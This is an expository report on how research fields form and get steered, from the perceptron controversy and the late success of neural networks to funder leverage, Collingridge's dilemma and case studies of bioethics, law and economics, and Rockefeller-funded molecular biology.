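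In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights can and cannot do. The best-known limitation concerns "exclusive or", in which a unit should switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. Each input must be enough by itself, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. The unit must stay off when neither input is on, so *t* cannot be negative. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. A network with another layer of units can solve the problem, but researchers had no good way to train one. Minsky and Papert guessed, without proof, that larger networks would also be a dead end.

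*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with participants to explain how a proof about the limits of the simplest neural networks came to be treated as evidence against all of them. The proof did not support that conclusion, and people said so at the time. In a 1970 review of Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected that no perceptron enthusiast would consider the single-layer machine typical, and that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". His objection had little effect because perceptron researchers had few allies by then.

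Two other important groups, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford and another at the Stanford Research Institute, had already moved to other work. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, had chosen symbolic AI. The Office of Naval Research paid only for Rosenblatt's small projects, partly because its officials doubted his larger ones would be useful. Olazaran also reports that symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had monopolised access to computers. The book therefore completed a decline that had begun several years earlier.

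Supporters of symbolic AI then used its success to argue for their approach. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, cited the lack of any specific competing explanation of intelligence as evidence for it. The dispute over neural networks was partly responsible for that lack. Minsky said in 1981 that *Perceptrons*, his book with Papert, had been "too good" because it left beginners nothing to do. Papert later protested that more than half of the book had been favourable to perceptrons, and in his essay *One AI or Many?* he described the standard history as a romantic story with echoes of a fairy tale. In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argued that the official version, in which researchers had to abandon neural networks, arose from symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy.

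### How the argument reopened

Neural network research survived the 1970s in places where symbolic AI researchers had less control over jobs and funding. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, Geoffrey Hinton in Britain and a few Americans kept working on neural networks. Many of them presented their work as research on memory, perception or the brain, so psychologists and neuroscientists could judge it by their own standards.

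In 1979 Hinton and James Anderson held a small meeting in La Jolla, California, for people doing similar work without knowing it. A group formed at the nearby University of California, San Diego, in 1981, and small meetings followed about once a year until 1984. In 1986 the group published two volumes on what it called parallel distributed processing. Its members had also developed *back-propagation*, which passes information about errors backwards from the output, into a practical way to train networks with several layers. This gave them an answer to the strongest objection from 1969.

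The group benefited from symbolic AI's poor results in recognising speech and images, and from growing interest in computers that do many things at once. Neural network researchers argued for such machines by pointing to the brain. A neuron takes a few thousandths of a second to respond, and a person can recognise a face in a few tenths of a second, so the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row. Because AI programs of the period needed millions of steps, the researchers concluded that the brain must do a great deal in parallel.

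### Lock-in or a lack of computers?

Neural networks became dominant only after 2012, more than 25 years after the argument reopened. Hooker explains much of the delay as a *hardware lottery*, in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which a machine can split into many simple calculations and do at the same time. Ordinary processors worked through instructions one after another and spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. Most of the special machines built in the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine, were better suited to the programming languages LISP and Prolog than to neural networks.

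Companies had developed graphics processors (GPUs) for video games to do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

Olazaran's history cannot show whether social lock-in or weak computers mattered more, because his method excludes the possibility that symbolic AI won by working better on the computers of the 1960s. He held that one side's technical superiority is a result of how a controversy ends, so it cannot explain the ending. His account still includes technical reasons for the result. Rosenblatt's group had not learned to train several layers. Early neural network machines also relied on analogue components, which store numbers as continuously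 varying voltages, and by about 1965 most customers preferred digital computers.

The falling price of computing gives a rough estimate of how much difference money would have made. Olazaran quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who calculated in 1987 that the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate, a funder who spent ten times as much on computers would have gained only five years. If the trend had continued, a computer that cost $3,000 in 2012 would have cost about 160,000 times as much in 1986, or nearly $500 million. A reader's comment on the LessWrong page *the perceptron controversy* similarly argues that neural networks twenty years earlier would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon.

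Researchers also lacked the data. The 2012 breakthrough depended on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web that nobody could have assembled in 1975.

Comparing countries also suggests that a lack of computing power and data was the main obstacle. Symbolic AI was less dominant in Europe than in the United States. James Lighthill's 1973 review of British AI gave as much attention to brain-inspired computing as to symbolic AI. If American funders and professors had been the main obstacle, neural networks should have succeeded earlier in Europe, but they didn't. The comparison is only suggestive, because European researchers had less money and were often more interested in the brain than in useful machines.

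Lock-in probably delayed the methods. Hooker dates the first version of back-propagation to 1963 and another to 1976, yet AI researchers took little notice until the late 1980s. Researchers could have run small networks on the computers of the 1970s, and training one with several layers would have answered Minsky and Papert's objections much sooner. Good software for neural networks also arrived late, and a patient funder could have paid for it earlier.

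The two explanations also overlap, because people build hardware for the research that already has customers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware design as well as adapt to it. But Hooker puts the cost of a new generation of chip at $30 million to $80 million, and a few neural network researchers could not have created a market like the one for video games.

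Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Lock-in probably set back work on neural network methods by a decade or more, but delayed the networks' large-scale success by much less. No affordable grant would have brought the 2012 breakthrough forward to 1980, but a funder in 1970 could have cheaply kept more people working on the approach, and they would have been ready when powerful enough computers arrived.

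### Shocks from money and shocks from results

Several shocks hit AI before neural networks became dominant, and not all of them helped newcomers. British funders cut their spending on AI, mainly robotics, after Lighthill's review, and American funders later cut robotics too. Symbolic AI remained dominant through the 1970s because the cuts did not bring rival approaches any funding. New money could also strengthen the incumbents. In 1981 Japan announced an $850 million computing project that emphasised symbolic methods, and the American and British governments responded with large programmes of their own. Symbolic AI then entered its most successful commercial period, selling programs that imitated expert advice.

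The shock of 2012 came from the ImageNet competition, where AlexNet, a neural network that Hinton and two of his students trained on GPUs, made errors on about 15 per cent of the images, against 26 per cent for the next-best entry. Sceptics could understand the result without accepting a theory of intelligence, and other laboratories could try the method themselves. In Kuhn's terms, this was an impressive achievement that left plenty of puzzles for others to solve. Many machine learning researchers had thought neural networks impractical and theoretically inelegant. GPUs made them practical, and good results made the theoretical objection less important.

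### Who adapted after 2012

Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 researchers who published between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine learning conferences. They used software to measure how closely the text of each researcher's new papers resembled that of their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, and called this *persistence*. They measured a paper's impact by its citation rank among papers from the same conference and year.

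After 2012, researchers who stayed close to their old work published more but had slightly less impact. A 10-point rise in persistence went with about 0.28 more papers a year and a fall of about 1.8 percentile points in impact. The difference in impact was near zero until 2015 and grew to about 2.8 points by 2022. Roughly a fifth of it arose because persistent researchers worked on topics that were going out of fashion.

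The evidence that persistence caused the lower impact is limited. When Bao and colleagues compared 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent member of each pair had an impact about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers who moved furthest may also have had the skills that transferred best to deep learning.

Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful researchers and long-standing teams adapted more slowly. Slower adaptation was linked much more strongly to past productivity than to citations. Their analysis compares different years in the same person's career and combines the years before and after 2012, so it shows that researchers tend to stay close to their earlier work after a productive year. It is weaker evidence that the field's leaders as a group resisted deep learning.

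They also suggest that a shock like this creates openings for lower-status researchers even when no incumbent leaves, because it makes the incumbents' expertise less valuable. But the number of researchers from the original group who appear in their data fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, and those who left tended to be junior, less productive and less cited. Researchers whose earlier work was close to deep learning published more after 2012 than others did, and had less need to change direction.

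In 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, and within a few years it ranked alongside ICML and NeurIPS. Bao and colleagues compared the keywords in the three conferences' abstracts and found that the two older conferences became steadily more like ICLR. They could not tell whether reviewers had changed their preferences or authors had submitted different work.

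Many of ICLR's founders had long been central contributors to the older conferences. They had a striking result and the standing to build an institution around it. Rosenblatt's group in 1970 had no comparable result and too few allies.

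## When outsiders can steer a field

Governments and foundations usually lack the advantages that ICLR's founders had, and they have to influence researchers who already have their own ideas about what to study. In the 1970s scholars began to ask whether this is easier at some stages of a field's development than at others.

### The finalization theory

The Starnberg group thought that whether outsiders can steer a field depends on how far the field's own theory has developed. Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn worked out the idea and called it *finalization*, from the Latin *finis*, an end or purpose. They described three phases.

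In the exploratory phase, a field has no theory strong enough for its members to tell which problems matter or which to take up next. The group's examples were mechanics before Newton, chemistry before Lavoisier and Dalton, electrodynamics before Maxwell, evolutionary biology before Darwin, and genetics before the discovery of DNA's double helix. The group also placed neurobiology and cancer research in this phase. Researchers can study almost any puzzling phenomenon at this point, so an outsider with a practical goal can steer them toward one relevant to that goal. Connecting research to practical goals also brings the field money and institutional support.

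Once researchers have a strong theory, they spend their time developing it and working on the problems it raises. A patron with other interests would have had trouble distracting Coulomb from the force between point charges.

A field reaches the mature phase when a general theory has answered its fundamental questions. Researchers can then apply the theory to many new problems, but it gives them no reason to choose one over another, so outside goals can determine the choice. Fluid mechanics is an example. Physicists have had general equations for the flow of air and water since the nineteenth century, but in most practical cases these are too hard to solve directly. Researchers therefore develop more specialised theories, and whether they do so for aircraft wings or for furnaces depends largely on who needs the answer. In the original 1973 paper, Böhme et al. distinguished this from the ordinary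 application of finished science, because the outside goals guide the development of new theory.

The same paper suggested two other ways a field might open up. Its members might partly give up the search for causal explanations, as the paper suggested was happening in psychology, or they might have to combine their usual analytical methods with ecological ones.

Critics objected that the group never showed that theories become complete in the sense it needed. Newton's mechanics is complete in a modest sense, because engineers can use it to design a bridge without expecting to revise the theory. But a physicist in 1880 might have thought physics as a whole was complete in this way, and relativity and quantum theory then raised new fundamental problems. Nobody can tell when a field has a complete theory if that means one that leaves nothing fundamental to discover. If it only means a theory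 that researchers have stopped trying to improve, the finalization theory comes close to saying just that researchers are easier to persuade when they have no agenda of their own.

Schäfer (1983) replied to the critics on the group's behalf in *The Finalization Debate*. According to Czerniak (2013), in *Gernota Böhmego idea końca ery baconiańskiej*, Böhme later came to question the assumption that scientific progress goes together with human welfare, and in doing so revised much of the earlier theory. Mayntz (1998) counted finalization among several approaches whose serious weaknesses kept them from explaining how practical demands shape science.

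A more modest version may still be useful to a funder. It requires judging only whether a field's members agree on what to do next, not whether a theory is complete. A funder could ask twenty researchers separately which problem the field should solve next, and why. If the answers are similar, a grant for something else will probably attract few of the best people. If the answers vary widely, there is room for a goal set from outside, whether the field is very young or has answered its main questions. On this view, a field can have a late window as well as an early one, besides any that crises or technical shocks create.

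But people who can choose a young field's topics may still choose badly, as the early study of electricity suggests.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the same difficulty for technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow".

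Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution and leaded petrol. Those problems are now obvious, but the car is difficult to change.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a new technology's effects are hard to know early on. The technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only once people use it on a large scale. Later change is difficult because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Collingridge called this *entrenchment*.

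Research fields become locked in much as technologies become entrenched. A biologist who wanted to replace Delbrück's seven phage strains in 1960 would have had to give up easy comparison with more than fifteen years of results. Ideas are easier to revive than technologies, though, because they stay in print and small groups can take them up again with few resources, as happened with neural networks.

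Research fields and cars differ more in what outsiders can learn over time. Researchers can learn something about a new approach from small experiments, whereas some effects of the car could appear only after millions of people were driving. But drivers eventually saw the smog without having to look for it. A field that drops an approach stops collecting evidence about it, as the doctors in Zollman's model did. Waiting therefore improves an outsider's judgement only if someone keeps testing the alternatives.

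A forecast can also come true because people act on it. Collingridge noticed this among energy planners, who built more power stations because they expected demand to grow. Consumers then used more energy because more was available, and the forecast looked correct. A funder who trains students in the approach that seems likely to win could be misled in the same way.

Outsiders also depend on a field's experts to tell them how the field is doing. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes what Collingridge's work calls the "Kehoe" problem, in which a few experts dominate a field and its agenda. Kehoe was the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Unequal funding and official secrecy make such errors harder to detect. As a field settles, its leaders may therefore gain control over the evidence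 a funder would need to judge whether it has settled well.

### Decisions that are easy to reverse

Collingridge did not think better forecasting could solve the problem, because someone developing a new technology cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He recommended making decisions *corrigible*, or easy to correct. If such a decision is mistaken, people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, and it does little harm before they correct it. He equated this with choosing systems that are easy to control and with keeping one's options open.

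Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody knew what a correction would cost, because mistakes with such options waste less. He distrusted projects that required long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and special infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A research funder who followed this advice might make ten three-year grants instead of endowing one institute, or buy general-purpose computers instead of a machine that suits a single method. Collingridge accepted that flexibility is expensive, and ten small groups may never be able to do what one institute could.

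Croy's main objection is that nobody can work out early on how much flexibility is worth having. In 1908 nobody could predict air pollution from cars, so nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it. Mistakes are bound to happen, but they may be too small or too rare to justify expensive precautions. Every decision also closes some options and opens others. The important thing is to have good options, and recognising them requires some ability to predict. When a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS cure, a faster and less flexible path can be reasonable.

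Croy instead treats ignorance as a matter of degree. In complete ignorance, one might as well choose at random. With a little knowledge, it makes sense to pursue a varied set of options, including some that are easy to reverse. As predictions improve, the case for a particular path becomes stronger and variety matters less. Most real decisions fall in between. Someone introducing an electric car in 1990 could not foresee everything, but knew far more than the carmakers of 1908.

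### Balancing influence against knowledge

If knowledge grows gradually while influence shrinks, the best time to intervene depends on how fast each changes. The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that a new field could go in either of two directions, and that one is better. A funder can push it towards one of them. Let *L*, for leverage, be the value of the push if the funder picks the better direction, and assume that picking the worse one does equal damage. If *p* is the chance of picking the better one, the expected gain is

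*pL* − (1 − *p*)*L* = *L*(2*p* − 1)

At the earliest stage, the funder has full leverage (*L* = 1.0) but is barely better than chance at choosing (*p* = 0.55), so the expected gain is 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.10. The table covers three later stages for three rates at which leverage might fall, with leverage in brackets.

| Stage | Chance of choosing well (*p*) | Gain if leverage falls steadily | Gain if leverage collapses | Gain if leverage lasts |
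|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 0.55 | 0.10 (1.0) | 0.10 (1.0) | 0.10 (1.0) |
| Early | 0.70 | 0.28 (0.7) | 0.08 (0.2) | 0.36 (0.9) |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.24 (0.4) | 0.03 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.8) |
| Late | 0.85 | 0.14 (0.2) | 0.007 (0.01) | 0.49 (0.7) |

If leverage falls steadily, the best time to act is early but not at the very beginning. Moving from the earliest stage to the next raises 2*p* − 1 from 0.1 to 0.4, so waiting is worthwhile if the funder keeps more than a quarter of the original leverage. If leverage collapses, the funder should act at once despite knowing very little, but if it lasts, the funder can take more time.

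The averages don't show the risk of doing harm. A funder who acts at the earliest stage has a 45 per cent chance of doing damage of 1.0, and one who acts at the next stage, if leverage falls steadily, has a 30 per cent chance of doing damage of 0.7. A funder with bad advisers could also be wrong more than half the time. If *p* is 0.45, the expected result at full leverage is a loss of 0.10, and waiting reduces the loss even if the advice never improves.

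Much of the disagreement about early steering is about these two quantities. People who think early steering is powerful believe that leverage starts high and falls quickly, and that a thoughtful founder can do noticeably better than chance. Those who think technology and evidence decide a field's direction would say leverage is close to zero at every stage, so good timing would hardly help.

### What it costs to redirect a scientist

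One measurable part of leverage is how much money it takes to get researchers to change topic. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated this from applications to the NIH. Most NIH grants let scientists propose their own ideas, but the agency also issues targeted calls, each with money set aside for a fairly narrow subject. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, puts the usual amount at about $2 million to $3 million and gives childhood brain tumours as an example.

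Myers used the same PubMed software as Azoulay and colleagues to measure how closely each call resembled each scientist's earlier publications. The software gives extra weight to rare subject terms. The data covered roughly 140,000 potential applicants and 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call. Scientists applied in about one in 1,800 of these pairings.

Each decision to apply or not is evidence of how scientists weigh money against familiarity. If a better-funded call on a less familiar topic draws as many applications as a smaller call on a familiar one, the extra money has just made up for the topic being less familiar. Myers also had to account for competition, because a larger call attracts more rivals. The model predicted each scientist's chance of applying and summed these chances to estimate how many competitors an applicant would expect.

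Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to accept a topic one standard deviation further from their previous work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, which put the extra funding at $1 million a year and described the change in topic as "qualitatively small".

Myers illustrates the size of the change with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project for her would be something like a vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus in the same kind of monkey. A dengue vaccine trial in the monkeys would be about one standard deviation closer to her old work. It would therefore take the fourfold increase to move her from one monkey vaccine to another, slightly less familiar one. Scientists would expect roughly $4 million for a change of 30 per cent, which is common in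 the data. That is more than the NIH awards under any of its usual grants.

Familiarity with a call's subject influenced scientists' decisions to apply far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call raised a scientist's chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

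Several things could make it hard for scientists to change topics. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and specialised knowledge takes years to acquire. Scientists also have preferences about what they study. Changing topics may also hurt their careers, since work far from a researcher's previous topics generally has less impact. Bao and colleagues found a modest effect in the opposite direction in machine learning after 2012, so the penalty may shrink or reverse just after a shock to a field.

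Myers's estimate probably reflects more than the difficulty of changing topics. Scientists may ignore an unfamiliar call because they expect to lose to specialists, and the model does not separate this from the difficulty of retraining. NIH staff also said they use targeted calls to fill gaps, so the topics may be ones that scientists already found unattractive. Both factors would make a given change of topic look more expensive than it would be if a funder guaranteed the money and chose an appealing subject.

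Myers also checked whether the grants changed what winners did, by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, so they had not just reworded their applications. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a grant of this size seems to change a scientist's direction only temporarily.

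Some of the results are more encouraging for funders. Targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost, according to the published article. The earlier draft found the costs and benefits of targeted and open research about equal.

Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist change a laboratory's focus. A funder could offer one, with money for retraining and no papers due for two years. Supporting people who have not yet chosen a topic may be cheaper. Nearly everyone in Myers's study already had a research record to leave behind, whereas a first-year doctoral student has little. Most future members of a young field have not yet joined it. If a field doubles in size every three years and nobody leaves, three quarters of its members in six years will be newcomers. Delbrück's summer course was aimed at such people, and it did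 not have to draw them away from existing research programmes.

Prizes may also attract researchers to a topic without paying each of them to move. Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon finds study* describes a comparison covering more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. Researchers matched each topic associated with a prize to five others that had grown in the same way over the previous decade. The prize-winning topics then grew faster. Prize committees may be good at spotting topics about to take off, so their judgement could explain some of the difference.

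### Backing several approaches or one

A funder who knows little can still help early on by trying to keep later choices open. In the illustration with steadily falling leverage, the best available gain was 0.28, at the early stage. Suppose the funder supports both directions until the middle stage, and this keeps leverage at 0.7 instead of letting it fall to 0.4. By then *p* is 0.80, so the expected gain is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. This is 0.14 more than the earlier best, so the funder should support both directions if doing so costs less than 0.14, measured in the same units.

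Waiting without supporting anyone could be much worse. If the weaker group disbands after the early stage, nobody learns more about its approach, and *p* might stay at 0.70. Leverage would have fallen to 0.4 by the middle stage, so the expected gain would be only 0.16. So it matters a good deal whether a cautious funder is paying for tests or just postponing a decision.

Some spending makes sense whichever approach proves better. Besides shared data, a funder can pay for a fair test that either approach could fail. Students who learn methods from more than one school can switch more easily later. Small grants to a rival approach also give the funder someone to consult whose career does not depend on the leading one, which reduces the Kehoe problem. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and did not object to their acting as advocates, as long as others could criticise them.

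Permanent professorships, specialised machines and a standard curriculum suit a funder who has good reason to prefer one agenda. They are hard to reverse, which lets researchers plan around them. They also bring benefits of scale that small, flexible grants lack. A funder who divides money among rival agendas for too long may leave each group too small to show what its approach can do.

Committing early can still be sensible if the options are about equally good and most of the benefit comes from everyone choosing the same one. Delbrück could choose seven phage strains without knowing whether they were the best set, because any reasonable set would have let biologists compare results. Even a poor choice would have done much less harm than letting everyone continue to use different strains. Committing early to a theory of what genes are made of would have been riskier, because a wrong choice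 could have sent the whole group after the wrong molecule.

For choices of that second kind, a funder could commit in stages. It might support two approaches for five years, agree with both groups at the start on a test, and then give most of the money to whichever does better, with a small reserve for the other. The fifth year is likely to be the hardest, because by then grantees with jobs to protect, the staff who chose them, and advisers from within the field will all have reasons to reinterpret the test.

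## What funders achieved in bioethics, law and economics, and molecular biology

Funders seldom agree on such a test in advance, so most evidence of what their money achieved comes from later histories. Bioethics, law and economics, and molecular biology are three of the best-known cases. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) covered bioethics, law and economics, and several other fields for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that hoped to apply the lessons to research on the risks of advanced AI. In all three cases, American foundations paid for work while the field was young and the field later became a normal part of academic life, but it is harder to tell how much the funding contributed to that success.

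### Medical ethics without the doctors

For most of the twentieth century, Americans treated doctors as the authorities on medical ethics, and doctors took the subject to mean competently doing what was best for the patient. In the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that technical competence could not answer. Scandals made these questions more urgent, above all the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Most doctors saw such questions as a distraction from treating patients, but theologians, philosophers and others began to study them full-time and came to call themselves bioethicists.

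Robert Baker, in a 2013 history that Muehlhauser quotes at length, traces this opening to the American Medical Association (AMA). From 1903 until the 1970s, the AMA left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles, so judges and officials who wanted authoritative advice had to look elsewhere. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their medical societies had kept their authority and bioethicists had less influence. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for instance, negotiated euthanasia practices with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in the major decisions.

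American foundations paid for places where the newcomers could work. Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center in 1969, with money from John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, among others. The centre hired researchers, ran workshops, invited visiting scholars and started the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second centre, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. The foundation also supported medical ethics programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin. Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders spent a total of $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

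### A textbook ready in time

In 1972 researchers asked 102 American medical schools how they taught medical ethics. None of the 94 that answered required a course in it. Fifteen taught nothing about it, 56 touched on it in courses such as psychiatry or legal medicine, and about a third offered an elective. By 1984, medical schools requiring an ethics course in the first two years had reached 84 per cent.

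Publishers had seen no market for textbooks while no school required the course. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, early members of the Kennedy Institute, published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. They organised the subject around four principles: respecting patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and acting justly. In Baker's account, instructors of the new courses used this book because it was available and doctors had written nothing comparable.

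Hospitals created a similar demand. In 1983 only 4.3 per cent of the larger hospitals in a national survey had an ethics committee. A presidential commission published a model law for setting up such committees, and two years later 60 per cent of hospitals had one. Committee members had little to guide them beyond the AMA's brief code, and they too learned to discuss cases in terms of the four principles.

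The early bioethicists tended to reason from duties more than from consequences, and they were warier of new medical techniques than most doctors. Bioethicists today hold more varied views, and many are utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences. But Muehlhauser thinks the laws and court decisions of the early years still have an outsized effect. The rules that came out of the early scholarship seem to have been harder to change than the scholars' views.

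Funders paid people to work on bioethics before courts, hospitals and medical schools needed answers. They did not create the demand for the field, and nothing in these histories suggests that they chose the four principles. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, in a 2008 history, thought it highly likely that the field would have failed at the start without grants from foundations and federal agencies. Muehlhauser, who is more cautious, thinks it would have grown much more slowly without the early philanthropists, but that nobody can be sure. He also thinks they were lucky that ordinary methods had such a large effect.

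Baker's comparison with Europe suggests that the doctors' neglect mattered a great deal, but it cannot show whether American bioethicists would have filled the gap without grants. The money may have mattered most for timing. If the Kennedy Institute had opened ten years later, medical schools would still have needed a textbook in the early 1980s, and doctors might have written it.

### Economics for lawyers

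Law and economics started with more ideas than bioethics did. Its scholars use economic reasoning to explain and judge legal rules. In accident law, for example, they would call someone careless for skipping a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. If a $50 railing would prevent a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 injury, the expected loss is $100, so the owner should have put up the railing.

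Law and economics took shape at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. One founder, Aaron Director, came there with Volker Fund money that the economist Friedrich Hayek had arranged. Few people had applied economics to most areas of law, so newcomers could make a reputation quickly. Douglas Baird, who later became dean of Chicago's law school, recalled winning tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy scholars that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. He also had articles accepted by a leading law review within four days of thinking of them.

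The legal scholar Henry Manne did more than anyone else to turn these ideas into a field with jobs and training. He raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and for the first law-and-economics research centre, which opened at the University of Miami in 1974. He also raised money for fellowships that let economists take law degrees. Sixteen of the 33 fellows got academic posts, mostly in law schools.

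The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative funder, learned about law and economics from Manne and in the early 1980s began to pay for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and eight more, including Stanford and Columbia, opened Olin-funded programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989. Steven Teles, whose 2008 book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* is the standard history, judged law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law of the previous thirty years.

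### What judges did after the course

Manne's best-known project was a two-week economics course for federal judges, which ran from 1976 to 1998. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. The teachers included the free-market economist Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson, although one regular instructor recalled that the liberals mostly taught uncontroversial topics.

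*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) measured whether the course changed judges' decisions. It compared changes in each attending judge's decisions with changes among colleagues who attended in other years, because judges who never attended already differed from those who did. When a judge attended depended partly on chance, since Manne admitted judges in the order they applied and had more applicants than places for about a decade. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course did not select different cases than their colleagues did.

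The researchers used about 200,000 appeal court cases and a million criminal sentences. After the course, appeal judges used about 0.3 standard deviations more economic language in their opinions and became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send convicted defendants to prison, which is surprising because criminal law was not a main topic of the course. For drug offences, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. Ash and colleagues connect this with Friedman's argument for legalising drugs.

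The evidence is weaker for some of these effects than for others. Judges' votes on the regulatory agencies had already begun to shift in the three years before they took the course, so some may have signed up because their views were changing, though this earlier shift disappears in several alternative versions of the analysis. The results for language and agency votes also depend on weighting all judges equally, regardless of how many cases they decided. The method can only detect effects over about six years, because the comparison judges eventually took the course too.

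When the researchers added judges who never attended the course, they could no longer detect its effect on language, although its effects on agency votes and sentencing remained. They think the other judges were picking up economics elsewhere. If so, the course changed judges' language mainly by hastening a shift that was coming anyway.

Ash and colleagues also roughly estimated the course's overall effect. By their lowest estimate, it made an appeal judge 5 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote in economic cases. Since 40 per cent of appeal judges attended, it would have raised the average by 2 points. Conservative voting rose by about 20 points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so the course could account for a tenth of the rise.

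Manne's donors may not have got what they most wanted. He had asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, stressing the course's relevance to antitrust law, which limits monopolies and price-fixing. All eleven paid. Ash and colleagues listed more lenient antitrust rulings among the course's effects in the abstract of an earlier draft, but they left antitrust out of the published abstract. In the later manuscript, they described the antitrust results as mixed, with only about 100 cases in the main analysis.

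This is unusually good evidence about a field-building project, but it concerns the people who used the field's ideas and doesn't measure how much the Olin programmes changed what law professors studied. The programmes probably made the field spread much faster, since schools copied one another's centres. Baird's memories suggest that capable young scholars would have been drawn to the subject anyway, because it offered so many easy problems.

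### Spread bets and an unwelcome report

The same conservative foundations had less success elsewhere in the law. They had funded regional law firms to argue conservative causes in court, but these firms depended on local businessmen, who tended to set aside their free-market principles when government intervention favoured their own companies.

In a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation, Michael Horowitz criticised almost everything the movement had built in the law. He recommended organising by issue instead of region, depending less on business, and competing with liberals in the universities over the long term. Several foundations changed their grants accordingly. A second generation of firms, such as the Institute for Justice, founded in 1991, won important cases at the Supreme Court and had far more success there than the first generation.

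Teles concluded that successful patrons spread their bets and learn from the results rather than relying on a grand plan. They judged the results mostly by staying close to the people they funded, because changes in the climate of opinion are hard to measure. He also noticed that much of the benefit was a by-product. Manne's seminars created a network of like-minded professors and judges, but people attended because they found the seminars intellectually exciting.

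Relying on trusted insiders is risky because they may all share the same mistaken view of how things are going. Horowitz was useful because he was willing to tell the funders that their favourite projects had failed. Teles warned other movements against copying the conservatives' organisations, which addressed that movement's particular weaknesses at the time.

The Olin Foundation's history also suggests how experimenting with several approaches can lead to a large commitment. Manne had tried out seminars, fellowships and a research centre before Olin paid for centres at the elite schools, so the foundation knew a good deal about the field when it chose to concentrate on it.

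### Warren Weaver's concentrated bet

Warren Weaver, a mathematical physicist who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932, is famous for doing nearly the opposite. According to FreakTakes, a blog on the history of research funding, Weaver spent about 80 per cent of the division's budget on one young field for roughly two decades. That field became molecular biology, the study of life at the scale of molecules such as proteins and DNA.

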